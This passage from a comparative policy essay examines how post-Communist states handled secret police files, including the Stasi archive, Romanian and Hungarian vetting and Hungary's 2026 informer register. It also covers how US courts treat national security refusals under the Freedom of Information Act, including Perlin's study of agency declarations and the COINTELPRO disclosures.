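| Germany | A commissioner from October 1990, the federal archive since 2021 | Most of the archive, but little from foreign intelligence | Victims, some relatives, researchers, media and employers | Open to the people they informed on | Employers could dismiss them |
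| Czech Republic | Ministries and successor services, then a separate archive from 2008 | Perhaps 70% | Any adult, with nothing blacked out | Open, with a list online since 2003 | Barred them from many senior posts |
| Poland | Successor services, then an independent institute from 2000 | Unknown, with heavy losses among informers' files | Victims, researchers and journalists, and anyone for files on office holders | Open to victims and researchers | Removed those who lied about their past |
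| Hungary | Successor services, then a historical archive from 1997, though some files stayed secret | Unknown | Victims and researchers, and since November 2026 anyone for the registers | Hidden from victims at first, now online | Published their names if they would not resign |
| Romania | The successor service, which passed many files to a council in 2006 | Over 1.9 million files, with unknown losses | Citizens, for their own files | Open to victims in law, often not in practice | Published the finding |

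### Who took the files

At the end of November 1989, East Germans saw smoke over Stasi offices and concluded that officers were burning papers. Citizens occupied the offices over the following weeks and took the Berlin headquarters on 15 January 1990.

The protesters then had to stop the new German state from sealing the Stasi files. *Privacy Rights and the Rights of Political Victims* (Danielson, 2004) describes how Communists tried to destroy the files, West German archivists and politicians tried to restrict them, and dissidents tried to open them. The unification treaty at first assigned the files to the Federal Archives, which would have closed them for many years. Protesters occupied the Stasi headquarters again in September 1990, and the two governments agreed to open the files. Joachim Gauck took charge of them as special commissioner on 3 October, the day of unification. Parliament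 passed the Stasi Records Act in November 1991 with the support of all mainstream parties, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).

The occupation saved most of the central archive. Losses were heavier among the papers in officers' own rooms, and included files on informers who were still active in 1989. The foreign intelligence branch destroyed its records in 1990, which Maddrell says was at the Soviet government's insistence. The United States later handed over 300,000 digital records made from copies of the branch's card indexes, which restored part of the lost information.

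The Romanian Intelligence Service succeeded the Securitate, Romania's Communist secret police, in March 1990 and kept its files. In December 1999 parliament created a council to hold and study them, but the public had no practical access until 2006. The intelligence service then handed over many files but kept many others on grounds of national security, a term the government had not defined. The files it kept included some on leading politicians, whom the council was supposed to vet. Maddrell also reports that the service removed incriminating papers and withheld the card index that matches informers' code names to their real names.

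Nobody knows how many files are missing. The intelligence service says 27,000 were destroyed in the uprising of December 1989, while its own archivist has suggested 130,000. In the late 1960s the Communist Party had already ordered 273,805 files on party members who supplied information to be destroyed. The council therefore cannot conclusively clear anyone, and it has had to clear some committed Communists who very probably informed, because it found no document proving that they did.

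Custody of the files in Poland and Hungary fell between these two cases. In Poland, the successor services held the files through the 1990s and transferred most of them to the new Institute of National Remembrance between 2001 and 2005. By then, officers had destroyed many informers' files, and the institute cannot estimate how many. In Hungary, the security services kept whatever they still classified as secret and reviewed the classification themselves every three years. Politics.hu's *Parliaments votes to hand over communist era informant files to archives* (2017) reports that parliament authorised the government only in 2017 to give the historical archive the magnetic tapes that listed informers.

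A Hungarian government bill of June 2026 proposed that a commission of historians, archivists and serving intelligence officers decide which files to keep secret. According to Radio Svoboda's *В Угорщині розсекретять архіви комуністичних спецслужб. Мадяр вніс законопроєкт до парламенту* (2026), officials could previously withhold a file if its release would harm Hungary's foreign relations, but the bill would count only relations with countries in the European Union, the European Economic Area or NATO.

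### The Stasi Records Act

Under the Stasi Records Act, people's rights depend on their past relationship with the Stasi. Someone on whom the Stasi deliberately collected information counts as an "affected person" and may read everything the archive can find about them, without giving a reason. Someone who merely appears in another person's file must explain their interest and help the archive search for the information.

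Archive staff black out private information about other people but leave in the names of Stasi officers and informers. If a file gives only a code name, the reader can apply for the person's real name.

Close relatives may read the files of someone who has died or gone missing only for a few purposes, such as clearing that person of an accusation of informing. BStU's *Access for private individuals* excludes requests about property, family conflicts or the search for biological parents. Former Stasi staff and informers may generally see only their own personnel files, not the reports they wrote about others. They pay €76.69, according to the Stasi Records Archive's fees page, *Stasi Records Act*, while victims and close relatives can read files for free.

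The archive uses the Stasi's own papers to classify people as victims or informers, so a Stasi officer's mistake or lie can put someone in the wrong category. Section 4 of the act, as translated in Iuscomp's *Stasi Files Act*, offers a modest remedy by letting anyone who disputes what a file says about them have a remark to that effect added to it.

Researchers and journalists who request files must name a topic, such as the Stasi's methods, and show that they intend to publish. They normally receive victims' files with the names removed, unless the victim agrees or has been dead for more than 30 years. Since a 2006 amendment, university researchers can see unredacted files on certain conditions. Papers about politicians and other public figures are open only where they concern the person's public role, and the archive must notify the person first so that they can object. Journalists may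 publish an informer's name unless the informer's interests outweigh the case for publication, and this occasionally leads to lawsuits.

The archive also employed historians, who could read the unredacted originals. Maddrell credits them with much of what scholars know about the Stasi, but complains that outside researchers waited a long time and depended on a case officer to choose the right files. He says the archive's historians wrote little about the Stasi's large counter-intelligence operations and seldom compared it with other Communist services. Although the archive had no crimes of its own to hide, its control over access still influenced which questions historians could answer.

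Public bodies and some private employers had a separate right to ask the archive whether an employee or applicant had worked for the Stasi, but they did not have to ask. The archive told them what it had found, with copies of the relevant papers where appropriate, and they could use the information only for the purpose they had stated. The employer then decided what to do. The unification treaty called for removal from public office if the person's conduct was serious enough to make them "appear unsuitable" for it. The right to make these checks was due to expire at the end of 2006, but parliament extended it for a narrower group of posts, first to 2011 and then to 2019.

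### Romanian and Hungarian requests

By December 2011, 34,249 Romanians had asked to read their files, according to Stan's book *Transitional Justice in Post-Communist Romania* (2012), which Maddrell cites. That is about 16 in every 10,000 people, based on the 1989 population of 21.5 million. Hungarians made only about 5,000 requests between 1997 and 2000, according to Maddrell, who cites Stan's chapter on Hungary in a collection she edited in 2009.

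Maddrell compares the Romanian figure with the millions of German applications and concludes that Germans are more satisfied with their rights of access than Romanians or Hungarians are. But these numbers don't measure satisfaction, because people file requests when they expect to learn something, before they know whether the result will satisfy them.

The law and its administration offer simpler explanations for the low counts. Romanians could see almost no files before 2006. After that, they had to say which archive held the file, which ordinary citizens had little way of knowing. Some files were on military bases that civilians could not enter, and many applicants could not afford to travel to a distant archive.

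At first, Hungarians could read only what the secret police had written about them, and officials blacked out informers' names. A victim could learn that someone had reported a dinner party conversation but not which guest. By 2009 victims could also see the papers they needed to identify informers, so request counts from later years would better measure how many Hungarians wanted to know who had informed on them. Like many Germans, some people in all three countries would have preferred not to know.

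### What vetting found in Romania

Between 2000 and late 2011, the Romanian council identified 773 former Securitate officers and 189 former informers in public posts. Maddrell, again drawing on Stan's 2012 book, calls these a tiny percentage of the 15,087 officers and 144,289 informers the Securitate had in 1989. They work out to about 5 percent of the officers and 0.13 percent of the informers.

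Neither percentage is a detection rate, because the council looked for informers in public life and most of the 144,289 probably never held or sought a public post. Some had died or retired by the time the council began work. Some of the 189 may also have informed in the 1960s and stopped long before 1989, in which case they do not belong in the 1989 total.

Calculating a detection rate would require knowing how many of the people the council vetted had really been informers. If the true number was 200, the council found 189 of them, or about 95 percent. If it was 2,000, the council found only 9 percent. In both cases 189 divided by 144,289 is 0.13 percent, so that figure doesn't measure how well the council did.

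The elections of 2000 provide better evidence that the council did badly. Parties sent in their lists of candidates late, and the council had time to vet only 4,500. About 450 of them had an informer's file, but the council ruled that only 38 had been officers or informers. A Securitate officer could open a file on someone who never agreed to inform, so the other 400 or so were not necessarily guilty. But two-thirds of the 38 came from the governing pro-democracy coalition, some were former political prisoners, and none was a prominent former Communist. The main political parties nominated the eleven members of the council's governing body, which gave the public good reason to doubt its impartiality.

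The council identified more informers through own-file access than through vetting officials. In a note, Maddrell reports that it identified another 3,000 or so while preparing files for the people the Securitate had watched, about 16 times the number it found in public posts. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the informers in these files could have been anyone, not only people in public posts. Still, requests from victims led to names that the vetting of officials would not have produced.

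The findings had almost no consequences. Romanian law did not require anyone to resign, and six of the 38 candidates entered parliament. Maddrell reports that no politician had resigned or lost an elected post after the council identified them as an informer. In Hungary, a panel of judges could publish the names of informers who did not leave office, but none of the officials it identified resigned.

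Czech and Polish law went further. The Czechoslovak law of 1991 barred former officers, informers and Communist Party officials from many senior posts for five years. Between October 1991 and November 2005, the authorities issued 451,000 certificates and found in about 9,200 of them (2.03 percent) that the person had collaborated. Poland's law of 1997 let former informers keep their posts if they admitted their past, and penalised only those who lied about it.

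These outcomes fit Fox's argument that exposure needs a sanction behind it. An informer in Hungary or Romania risked embarrassment and could wait for it to pass. The Czech figures may understate the law's effect, because people who expected a bad certificate had good reason not to apply for posts that required a certificate. Maddrell notes that lustration encouraged former Communists to go into business, where a few may have become more influential than they would have been as officials.

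### Dismissals and trials in Germany

German employers dismissed many former Stasi informers, but nobody knows exactly how many. Maddrell cites an article by John Miller (1998) for an estimate of just over 10,000, and a chapter by Gary Bruce (2009) for an estimate that between 60,000 and 100,000 people had lost their jobs by 1996. A reliable total is hard to compile because employers, not the archive, decided whom to dismiss. The higher estimate covers collaboration "of one kind or another", so it may count a wider group of people.

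Ten thousand dismissals would be less than 1 percent of the 1.76 million checks on public employees, and 100,000 would be about 6 percent. Most of these employees presumably had no link to the Stasi. Many who did kept their jobs because their employers decided they had not done enough harm to justify dismissal.

The vetting also missed some of those most responsible for repression. It covered work for the Stasi but not membership of the ruling party, which the Stasi served, because the party had too many members to exclude them all. A teacher who had informed under pressure could therefore lose her job, while a party boss who had ordered repression faced no such check. Czech files had a similar gap because the security service stopped listing people as informers once they joined the party, though Czech law partly made up for this by excluding party officials too.

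Prosecutors also used the Stasi's records, which were the main source for tens of thousands of investigations. The Berlin state prosecutor, who handled the most important cases, had investigated about 23,000 cases by October 2000. Maddrell takes the results from Bernhard Jahntz's 2003 account in a German collection on the Stasi files.

| People on trial in Berlin | Accused | Convicted | Sent to prison |
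|---|---|---|---|
| Former Stasi officers | 101 | 33 | 1 |
| Judges and lawyers | 226 | 53 | A minority of those convicted |
| Officials, doctors and coaches who doped athletes | 49 | 36 | 0 |
| People accused of violence against escapees at the border | 246 | 123 | 25 |

The courts convicted a third of the accused Stasi officers and half of the defendants in border cases. There were few trials, mainly because Germany's constitution forbids retroactive punishment and the unification treaty allowed prosecution only for acts that had been crimes when people committed them. Much of what the Stasi did, such as having people sacked or turning their friends against them, was not a crime in East Germany, or not one for which a court could hold a junior officer responsible. No court convicted anyone of illegally tapping a telephone or opening a letter.

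Former East German leaders defended killings at the border by arguing that East German law had allowed guards to shoot. German courts rejected this argument because East Germany's constitution and the human rights treaties it had signed required it to protect life, and the European Court of Human Rights agreed. Courts could have applied the same reasoning to the imprisonment of dissidents, but Germany's highest criminal court reserved it for extreme violations. Judges who had imprisoned dissidents therefore mostly escaped punishment.

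The German record suggests that opening secret files can lead to thousands of dismissals but very few convictions. Employers could dismiss people whose past conduct made them unsuitable for the job, while a conviction required proof that they had broken a law in force at the time. Someone who learned from the files who had bugged his flat could not have that person prosecuted.

Maddrell, who again relies on Stan, says that no former Communist country except Germany tried more than 36 people for crimes of the Communist period. That figure may be too low for Poland, where the Institute of National Remembrance reports that its prosecutors indicted 371 people between 2000 and 2008. However, the Institute's total includes people charged with Nazi crimes, and some of the accused may never have stood trial.

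### Selective leaks and unreliable names

When only officials can read the files, one of them can ruin an opponent by leaking a few pages. In Romania, the files of leading Communists never surfaced, but extracts from the files of politicians who had risen since 1989 reached the newspapers. In Poland, politicians accused one another of having been informers throughout the 1990s, often with no basis in fact, and the resulting scandals helped persuade parliament to pass a lustration law.

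Leaks can also delay an official opening of the files. In April 1991 the Bulgarian newspaper *Fax* published an unofficial list naming 33 members of parliament as collaborators of the political police. The scandal blocked the opening of Bulgaria's files, and the country did not set up its present system for holding and disclosing them until 2006. In Czechoslovakia, a newspaper published an unofficial and incomplete list of informers in 1992, eleven years before the Czech interior ministry put an official one online.

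The historian Krisztián Ungváry argued in 2023 that Hungarian public figures would remain open to blackmail for as long as some people knew about their past and the public did not, as Newsit's *Ουγγαρία* (2026) reports. The prime minister, Péter Magyar, made much the same case when his government opened the registers, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary opens communist-era informer files* (2026) reports.

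Hungary put about 60,000 names from its communist-era informer files online on 4 November 2026, according to Reuters' *Hungary opens communist-era informer files in belated reckoning with Cold War past* (2026). Parliament had approved the change in September by 149 votes to none, with 35 abstentions. Anyone can search by name, date and place of birth, or code name. Cotidianul's *Peter Magyar deschide cutia Pandorei comunismului* (2026) lists the sources as informers' registration cards, a register of recruitments from 1957 to 1962, and a database of identities and code names.

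Full publication makes blackmail harder, because nobody can threaten to reveal what is already public. But it can also label people as informers on weak evidence. Nova's *Унгария разсекретява архивите на комунистическите тайни служби* (2026) reports that the names include people whom the service had only marked for recruitment, and historians warn that the service forced others to cooperate. According to Fakti.bg's *Hungary Opens State Security Files* (2026), the director of the Hungarian archive said that people should not believe everything the service wrote in its files.

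More detailed recruitment papers should follow by February 2027, but they cover only about 9,000 people. Hungary's database lists 50,000 to 60,000 names, so more than four in five entries will have no such papers to support or contradict them. In the 1990s, Bulgaria's Constitutional Court stopped the authorities from naming people for whom only registration documents survived. Hungary has now published names on evidence that may often be no better.

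Germany's procedure is slower but gives some protection against false entries. The archive warns public figures before it releases papers about them, and employers must consider each case individually before dismissing anyone. In Romania, critics have suggested that someone planted false evidence in files to discredit people who had never worked for the Securitate. Romanian readers can do little to check this, because the service that might have altered the files also decided which ones to hand over.

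Maddrell found no acts of revenge against former officers or informers anywhere in Central and Eastern Europe, although many people had feared that opening the files would lead to revenge.

### Courts, politicians and custody

Maddrell attributes the difference between Germany and Romania to the strength of their courts and of their former Communists. Germany had independent, confident courts, and its Communists had lost their state altogether. Romania's courts lacked independence, and former Communists governed the country until 1996.

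The political half of this explanation has good support. When Czechoslovakia split in 1993, both successor states inherited the lustration law of 1991. The Czechs kept it, while the Slovaks let it lapse in 1996. Since the text was the same, the difference must come from how the two countries' politicians treated it. The history is more complicated than Maddrell suggests, however. He calls Slovakia sluggish in opening its files, but according to the Czech archive's own account, after 2002 Slovakia increasingly gave researchers better access than the Czechs did.

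Politicians other than former Communists also resisted opening the files. Fakti.bg names Hungary's first post-Communist prime minister, the conservative József Antall, as the first opponent there, and says that Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, voted against disclosure more than 30 times after 2010. In Romania, even pro-democracy parties delayed the access law and protected informers in their own ranks.

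The political scientist Monika Nalepa offers an explanation for this in *Skeletons in the Closet* (2010). She argues that secret police had infiltrated the opposition as well, so opposition leaders who came to power had reason to fear what the files would reveal about their own side. Maddrell similarly says in passing that many civil rights activists did not want their own collaboration to become public. Nalepa's account explains Hungarian politics better than the strength of former Communists does, because it predicts resistance from any party that might have informers among its members.

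Stan's work supports Maddrell's account of Romania but cannot independently confirm it, because most of Maddrell's Romanian evidence comes from Stan. The passages he cites also point to a more immediate cause. The intelligence service kept or destroyed information to protect its own people and the former officers who had moved into parliament and government, while political parties controlled the council that was supposed to expose them.

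Strong courts did not always favour disclosure. Poland's conservative government blamed former Communists and security officers for widespread corruption, so in 2007 it tried to extend vetting from 27,000 people in important posts to several hundred thousand. The Constitutional Court struck down the law's central provisions. Maddrell's account of the Polish law draws on Cynthia Horne's 2009 article about late lustration in Poland and Romania. In Hungary, by contrast, the Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that parliament had to let people see what the security services held on them, which led to the creation of the archive.

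A court that protects individual rights may well help victims see their files and also stop the state from punishing people as a group. Maddrell thinks politics lay behind the Romanian court's rejection of a lustration bill in 2012. He may be right, but the court's stated reasons were that guilt must be individual and that laws must not apply retroactively, principles German courts also accept.

Differences in funding could also explain part of the gap in requests, even if the courts and politicians had been alike. In 2009 the German office had about 1,700 staff and a budget of €90.3 million, while the Hungarian archive had 99 staff. The German office could run a dozen regional branches and search all of them for each applicant, whereas Romanian applicants had to name the archive themselves.

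Custody is hard to separate from politics, because an elite that stays in power can usually keep its files. The order of events in Germany helps separate them. East German citizens occupied the Stasi's offices months before West German courts had any authority there, so those courts cannot explain why the files survived. If Romanian demonstrators had seized the Securitate's card index in December 1989, the Securitate's successor could not have withheld it from the council twenty years later. Political parties would still have chosen the council's members, and the council might still have named mostly those parties' opponents.

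## Requests for the records of security agencies still at work

The secret police files of Communist Europe opened because the services that kept them had collapsed. The CIA and the FBI still exist, hold their own files and make the first decision on any request to see them. Anyone they refuse can sue in a federal court, so American court decisions show how a right of access works against a security agency that is still operating.

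Few requests reach court. Perlin (2020) reports in *Defense and Deference* that requesters filed only 651 access lawsuits in 2017, when the federal government received 818,271 requests. In 2018, agencies cited national security as a ground for refusal in 0.49 percent of requests. Both figures cover the whole government, including the huge number of requests for immigration files, so they do not show how often the CIA refuses.

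### How a national security case works

The national security exemption covers records that are properly classified under a presidential order. The current order, from 2009, lets officials classify information in eight broad categories, such as military plans, intelligence sources and methods, and scientific or economic matters relating to national security. The official must expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. A judge can find that a record was improperly classified, so a "Secret" stamp alone is not enough in law to exempt it.

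A judge who decides such a case afresh, or "de novo", must determine whether the record meets the conditions for classification, not just whether the agency reasonably believed it did. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that judges could not question a classification, but Congress overturned that ruling a year later, over President Ford's veto. However, the committee report on the 1974 amendments also called for judges to give "substantial weight" to an agency's sworn account of a classified record, and judges have relied on that phrase ever since. A Department of Justice guide describes the judge's task as fresh review with appropriate deference to the executive's expertise, two requirements that conflict with each other.

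An agency official explains in a sworn declaration why release would do harm. The agency normally adds an index listing the withheld records and the exemption that covers each. It may also give the judge a classified declaration that the requester never sees. Judges rarely let requesters question officials or demand further documents.

In *Access to National Security Information Under the US Freedom of Information Act*, Schulhofer finds that judges often read the disputed records in private in the decade after 1974, but many courts then began to presume against doing so. Under one common test, the agency wins without an inspection if its explanation is logical and nothing in the evidence contradicts it or suggests bad faith. Requesters can seldom contradict the explanation because they have not seen the record. Schulhofer thinks this test almost restores the rule that Congress overturned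 in 1974.

An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA financed to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When a reporter asked for records about the project, the CIA would not say whether any existed, although newspapers had already published leaked details.

An agency can have good reason to refuse to confirm or deny that it holds a record. If the CIA told most people that it had no file on them and told one man that his file was secret, he would know that it was watching him. To hide whom it is watching, it has to give everyone the same answer. But that answer leaves a judge very little to examine, because the agency provides no list of records and acknowledges no record that the judge could read in private. Schulhofer cites a 2005 case in which a judge allowed the CIA to give this answer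 but worried that the agency's purpose was to conceal possible violations of law.

### Do judges test what agencies swear?

Perlin wanted to know whether a poor declaration hurts an agency's chances in court. She used a legal database to list federal decisions on the national security exemption from 2010 onwards. Courts in the District of Columbia Circuit hear a large share of these cases, so she took a random sample of those and examined every case she found elsewhere. She counted appeals separately, as well as decisions that dealt with several agencies or sets of records, which gave her 106 entries.

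She graded each declaration from 0 to 3 without looking at the outcome. She gave a 0 to declarations that merely repeated the wording of the president's order or said that damage would follow without explaining how. She gave a 3 to those that named a specific harm and explained how release would cause it. In her example of a good declaration, releasing a document about handing over a captured fighter to an unnamed ally could endanger the prisoner, disrupt the transfer and harm relations with the ally.

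Perlin gave the higher grade when in doubt, and graded as generously as she could when the agency had filed a classified declaration that she could not read. Ten Yale students who did not know the study's purpose graded a random set of declarations by the same criteria, and their average grade for each declaration matched hers.

| Grade of declaration | Entries | Withholding upheld | Decision put off | Withholding overturned |
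|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clearly inadequate) | 21 | 16 (76.2%) | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 26 | 18 (69.2%) | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 15 (83.3%) | 3 | 0 |
| 3 (clearly adequate) | 41 | 35 (85.4%) | 4 | 2 |

Judges upheld the withholding in 76.2 percent of the 21 entries with the worst declarations. They could have ordered the agency to explain itself better, but they put off a decision in only three. Perlin also ran a statistical model that allowed for the classification level, secret declarations, private inspection and the party of the presidents who had appointed the judges, and found that the quality of the declaration made no significant difference to the outcome. She concludes that most courts rubber-stamp the government's claims.

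The 76.2 percent rate supports her conclusion better than the model does. With only 21 entries, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 89 percent, but even 55 percent is high for a party that has the burden of proof and has barely explained itself. Judges upheld the best declarations nine percentage points more often than the worst, but the sample is too small for the model to show whether the real gap is zero or as large as about 30 points. Declarations may therefore matter much more than she could detect.

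Perlin acknowledges several other sources of error. Her grades are partly subjective, and the database may have missed some cases. She could not include cases without a published decision, and she left out those in which the agency voluntarily released more records. These exclusions matter little if the question is how judges behave, but they mean that her figures understate what a requester can get by suing. A poor declaration also does not show that the record should have been public, because some documents obviously need to be secret even when an official defends them lazily.

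Her results also weaken the common complaint that agencies file the same empty text in every case, since nearly 39 percent of the declarations were clearly adequate.

Judges defer to agencies in other access cases too. Perlin cites a 2002 study by the law professor Paul Verkuil, who expected courts that decide afresh to uphold 40 to 50 percent of refusals. They upheld 90 percent, and 89 percent when he left out the national security cases. Dangerous secrets therefore can't be the main reason requesters usually lose. Kwoka (2013), in *Deferring to Secrecy*, notes that courts uphold refusals under the access law substantially more often than they uphold agency decisions where the law requires deference. She blames much of this on court procedures peculiar to access cases.

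### Who wins?

Mart and Ginsburg (2014), in *[Dis-]Informing the People's Discretion*, looked for factors that predict when a court will order an agency to release records it has withheld on national security grounds, but they had few such orders to study. Perlin reports their count for the district courts in Washington, where requesters won at least partly in six of 163 decisions between 1974 and 2012, or 3.7 percent. In University of Chicago Law School's *Tom Ginsburg on "[Dis-]informing the People's Discretion*, an interview about the study, Ginsburg accepts a figure of 5 to 6 percent, which may be higher because it covers more courts. Perlin's own sample is similar, with five of 106 withholdings overturned.

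Agencies also seldom reverse a refusal before a case reaches court. Perlin estimates that the CIA fully or partly reverses about 0.7 percent of its national security refusals after internal appeals, and the National Security Agency about 0.2 percent. These figures are low partly because most requesters never appeal.

According to Mart and Ginsburg, the identity of the parties best predicted disclosure. The judges' politics made no apparent difference at most courts, but at the appeals court in Washington, panels dominated by Republican appointees never ordered disclosure. Requesters win so rarely that any pattern among the winners rests on few cases.

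Perlin says that Mart and Ginsburg also identified private inspection of the records by the judge as a factor that may affect the outcome. Inspection made no significant difference in her own sample, but judges there inspected in only a small share of cases. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because judges are more likely to inspect when they already doubt the agency, and those doubts may be part of the reason requesters win. In 2020 a judge decided to read the full Mueller report, on Russian interference in the 2016 election, because he had "grave concerns" about the objectivity of the process behind the redacted version. According to the Department of Justice's summary of the case, *Elec. Privacy Info. Ctr. v. DOJ* (2020), a judge may inspect records merely because of "uneasiness".

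Mart and Ginsburg also suggest that judges tend to think information is more accurate because it is secret, a tendency called the "secrecy heuristic". A judge with this bias could trust the agency more after reading a file in private.

Schulhofer takes a more favourable view of the courts. He finds that judges have compelled the release of important national security information fairly often, though he agrees that they usually defer too much. This is compatible with a low success rate if the few successes concern records that matter. He also points out that other lawsuits are a worse alternative, because the government can claim a "state secrets" privilege over a whole subject, and judges must dismiss the case if it cannot fairly proceed without the secret. Under the access law, an agency must justify what it withholds page by page.

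### What a special master found

A long lawsuit over the failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in April 1980 shows what an expert reader can add. The Washington Post asked the Defense Department for records of the mission in 1981. The department withheld all or part of some 2,000 documents, about 14,000 pages, and filed declarations with the court, along with twelve volumes of supporting material. The newspaper gave up because replying was too expensive, but its reporter Scott Armstrong carried on.

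The judge, Louis Oberdorfer, could not read all the documents himself, and his clerks had no security clearance. The Defense Department offered to draw a random sample for him, but he instead appointed Kenneth Bass as special master, an outsider who helps a court with a particular task. Bass was a lawyer who had worked on intelligence policy at the Justice Department, where he had held top-secret clearance. He was to read the files, choose a representative sample and set out each side's arguments, but the judge forbade him to recommend a decision.

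The department asked the appeals court to revoke the appointment. Wald (1988), writing for a divided court in *In Re United States Department of Defense*, refused and explained why the sampling method mattered. A random sample can miss unusual documents. If 20 of the 2,000 had been newspaper articles with a "Secret" stamp, a random sample of 28 would have missed all of them about three times in four. But an agency that picks its own "representative" documents may choose the ones easiest to defend.

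Bass read all the files and picked 28 documents that illustrated five kinds of dispute. Some, for instance, were apparently unclassified when officials wrote them and were classified later, perhaps after the request arrived. Others contained information that had already appeared in a book or in congressional hearings. Armstrong, who could not see the files, submitted four volumes of public material that he expected them to contain.

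After seeing Bass's report, the department asked to re-examine the sample. It then released the transcript of a press briefing that a general had given to many news organisations. It also admitted that many documents lacked the markings that the classification rules required, and promised to correct all 2,000. Perlin, citing a 1992 article by Robert Deyling, says the department released many documents, including the text of an Associated Press news report. In its declarations and index, the department had not told the court what these records were.

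Oberdorfer (1991), in *Washington Post v. United States Department of Defense*, found that the department had mostly met the lenient standard for showing harm, because the files described how the United States plans rescues and a hostile government could learn from them. But he rejected the department's claim that public information was irrelevant unless the government had officially released exactly the same details. He also found many of its explanations insufficient and ordered better ones for four documents.

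Bass supplied the understanding that a judge usually lacks, and he did so before the records were public. This required a determined plaintiff and took ten years. In 1992 the judge was still dealing with the government's objections to Bass's fees (Oberdorfer, 1992, *Washington Post v. U.S. Dept. of Defense*).

Releasing sampled documents can also hide a wider problem, an issue Ruth Bader Ginsburg (1991) addressed as an appeals judge in *Raymond T. Bonner, Appellant, v. United States Department of State*. If an agency releases the documents it cannot defend, the rest of the sample looks sound, although the same mistakes may affect hundreds of documents outside the sample. Three mistakes in a random sample of 28 would suggest about 214 among 2,000 documents. Bass's sample could not support such an estimate because he had chosen documents to represent disputes rather than to measure how common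 they were.

### The case for deference

Intelligence officers usually know far more than a judge about how a foreign government could use a document. Wrongly releasing a document is also harder to correct than wrongly withholding it, because a judge can order its release later but cannot make it secret again once it is published.

Agencies add that someone can combine harmless facts to uncover a secret, an argument known as the mosaic theory. In *Halperin v. CIA*, the requesters asked how much the CIA had paid in legal fees. The court saw no apparent way the figures alone could endanger national security, but it let the CIA withhold them because, together with other small leads, they might help identify a covert transaction.

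For example, suppose a released bill shows that the CIA paid a certain lawyer in March. A public register shows that he set up one company that month, and port records show that the company bought a ship in April. Each fact looks trivial alone, but together they identify the ship as the CIA's.

The mosaic theory is sound, but it has no obvious limit. Schulhofer cites cases in which courts let the CIA withhold its total budget for 1947 and intelligence briefings written for President Lyndon Johnson, who left office in 1969. One appeals court let the CIA withhold all the information it had collected from public sources, even newspaper clippings, because whoever reviewed it for release might overlook a clue that a foreign intelligence service would notice.

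Perlin and Schulhofer reply that agencies have expertise but are not neutral, and Perlin adds that even honest officials tend to be overcautious. Courts can also obtain expertise, as Oberdorfer did. Some defenders of deference argue that the constitution gives the president, as commander-in-chief, control over classified information. Perlin answers that a judge who checks whether an agency has followed the president's own order is not making security policy.

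How much a judge should defer to an agency depends on the question. An intelligence officer is better placed than a judge to predict how an enemy would use a list of radio frequencies, but a judge can decide whether a document is a news report, whether its contents are already in print and whether the right official reviewed it. Deference also requires the agency to have made a judgement, and the declarations that Perlin graded 0 barely contained one.

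Her own remedy is to make agencies state how likely the harm is, because classification levels indicate only how serious it would be. This might make officials think harder before they sign a declaration. However, a judge would struggle to check an estimate of, say, 5 percent, and nobody would find out whether it was accurate as long as the record stayed secret.

### How outsiders learned about COINTELPRO

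The history of COINTELPRO shows that a lawsuit can help outsiders get secret records when they already have some hint that the records exist. Wisser and Blanco-Rivera describe COINTELPRO as an FBI programme to disrupt organisations such as the Black Panther Party and Puerto Rican independence groups. It began in 1956 and ran for 15 years. The public could hardly request its records, because few people outside the Bureau knew it existed.

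In March 1971 a group of activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent stolen files to newspapers and members of Congress. The files showed that the FBI was watching students and black organisations. One sheet also contained the word "COINTELPRO" without explaining it, which gave outsiders the name they needed to request other records. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, formally ended the programme of that name the following month, before the public knew what the word meant. The risk of exposure probably influenced him, although nobody had yet used the access law to ask about COINTELPRO.

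Carl Stern, a reporter for NBC News, noticed the word and asked the government to explain it. When officials refused, he sued under the Freedom of Information Act. He received the first documents in December 1973 and more the following year. These included Hoover's own orders, so the government could no longer dismiss the programme as a rumour. Stern would not have known what to ask for without the burglary.

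In 1975 the Senate set up the Church Committee, chaired by Frank Church, to investigate the FBI, the CIA and other intelligence agencies. The immediate cause was newspaper reporting about CIA spying on Americans, so Stern deserves only part of the credit. The committee's staff could read files that no requester could get and question the officials who had written them. They counted more than 2,000 COINTELPRO actions and could see how they were connected. One was an anonymous letter to Martin Luther King, which he took as an attempt to drive him to suicide.

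No FBI official went to prison for COINTELPRO. The main consequences were that both houses of Congress later created permanent intelligence committees and that the attorney general issued guidelines in 1976 restricting the FBI's domestic investigations.

### A board that could order release

Unlike Stern and the Church Committee's staff, the Assassination Records Review Board could order agencies to release their files. Congress created the board in a 1992 law on the assassination of President Kennedy, after Oliver Stone's film *JFK* revived public suspicion. Its five members came from outside the government, and their staff had security clearance. The law presumed that every record should be public at once. An agency that wanted a delay had to provide clear and convincing evidence of harm, and only the president could overrule the board on the records of executive agencies.

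Between 1994 and 1998 the board voted on more than 27,000 records. Agencies agreed to release many thousands more without a vote, presumably because they expected to lose. By comparison, requesters in Washington won six cases in almost four decades. The board had an easier task, since its records were about 30 years old and Congress had passed a special law to open them. Even so, some of the same agencies released far more once they had to persuade a specialist body that could read the files and was not inclined to defer to them.

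The board depended on agencies to keep and find their records. In 1995 the Secret Service destroyed reports on some of Kennedy's trips in the autumn of 1963, although the 1992 law required agencies to preserve such material. In February 2025, more than 26 years after the board closed, the FBI said it had found about 2,400 more records connected with the assassination.

The law set 2017 as the deadline for full release but let the president postpone publication further, and both Donald Trump and Joe Biden did so. The government released most of the remaining material in 2025. By then almost all the officials whose conduct the files described were dead, so historians could scrutinise their work but no employer or court could discipline or punish them.

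### Mexico opens its files and abolishes its appeal body

Mexico opened the files of a political police force, the Federal Directorate of Security, while much of the rest of its security apparatus stayed in place. The directorate had spied on opponents of the Institutional Revolutionary Party, which governed the country for most of the twentieth century. The agency closed in 1985, but a civilian intelligence service took over its role, and the army kept its own archives.

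Vicente Fox won the presidency for an opposition party in 2000. Two years later he signed an access law and ordered security agencies to transfer their files on past abuses to the national archive. Citizens' groups had campaigned for both. Many of them wanted to know who was responsible for the killing of student protesters in Tlatelolco, a district of Mexico City, in October 1968.

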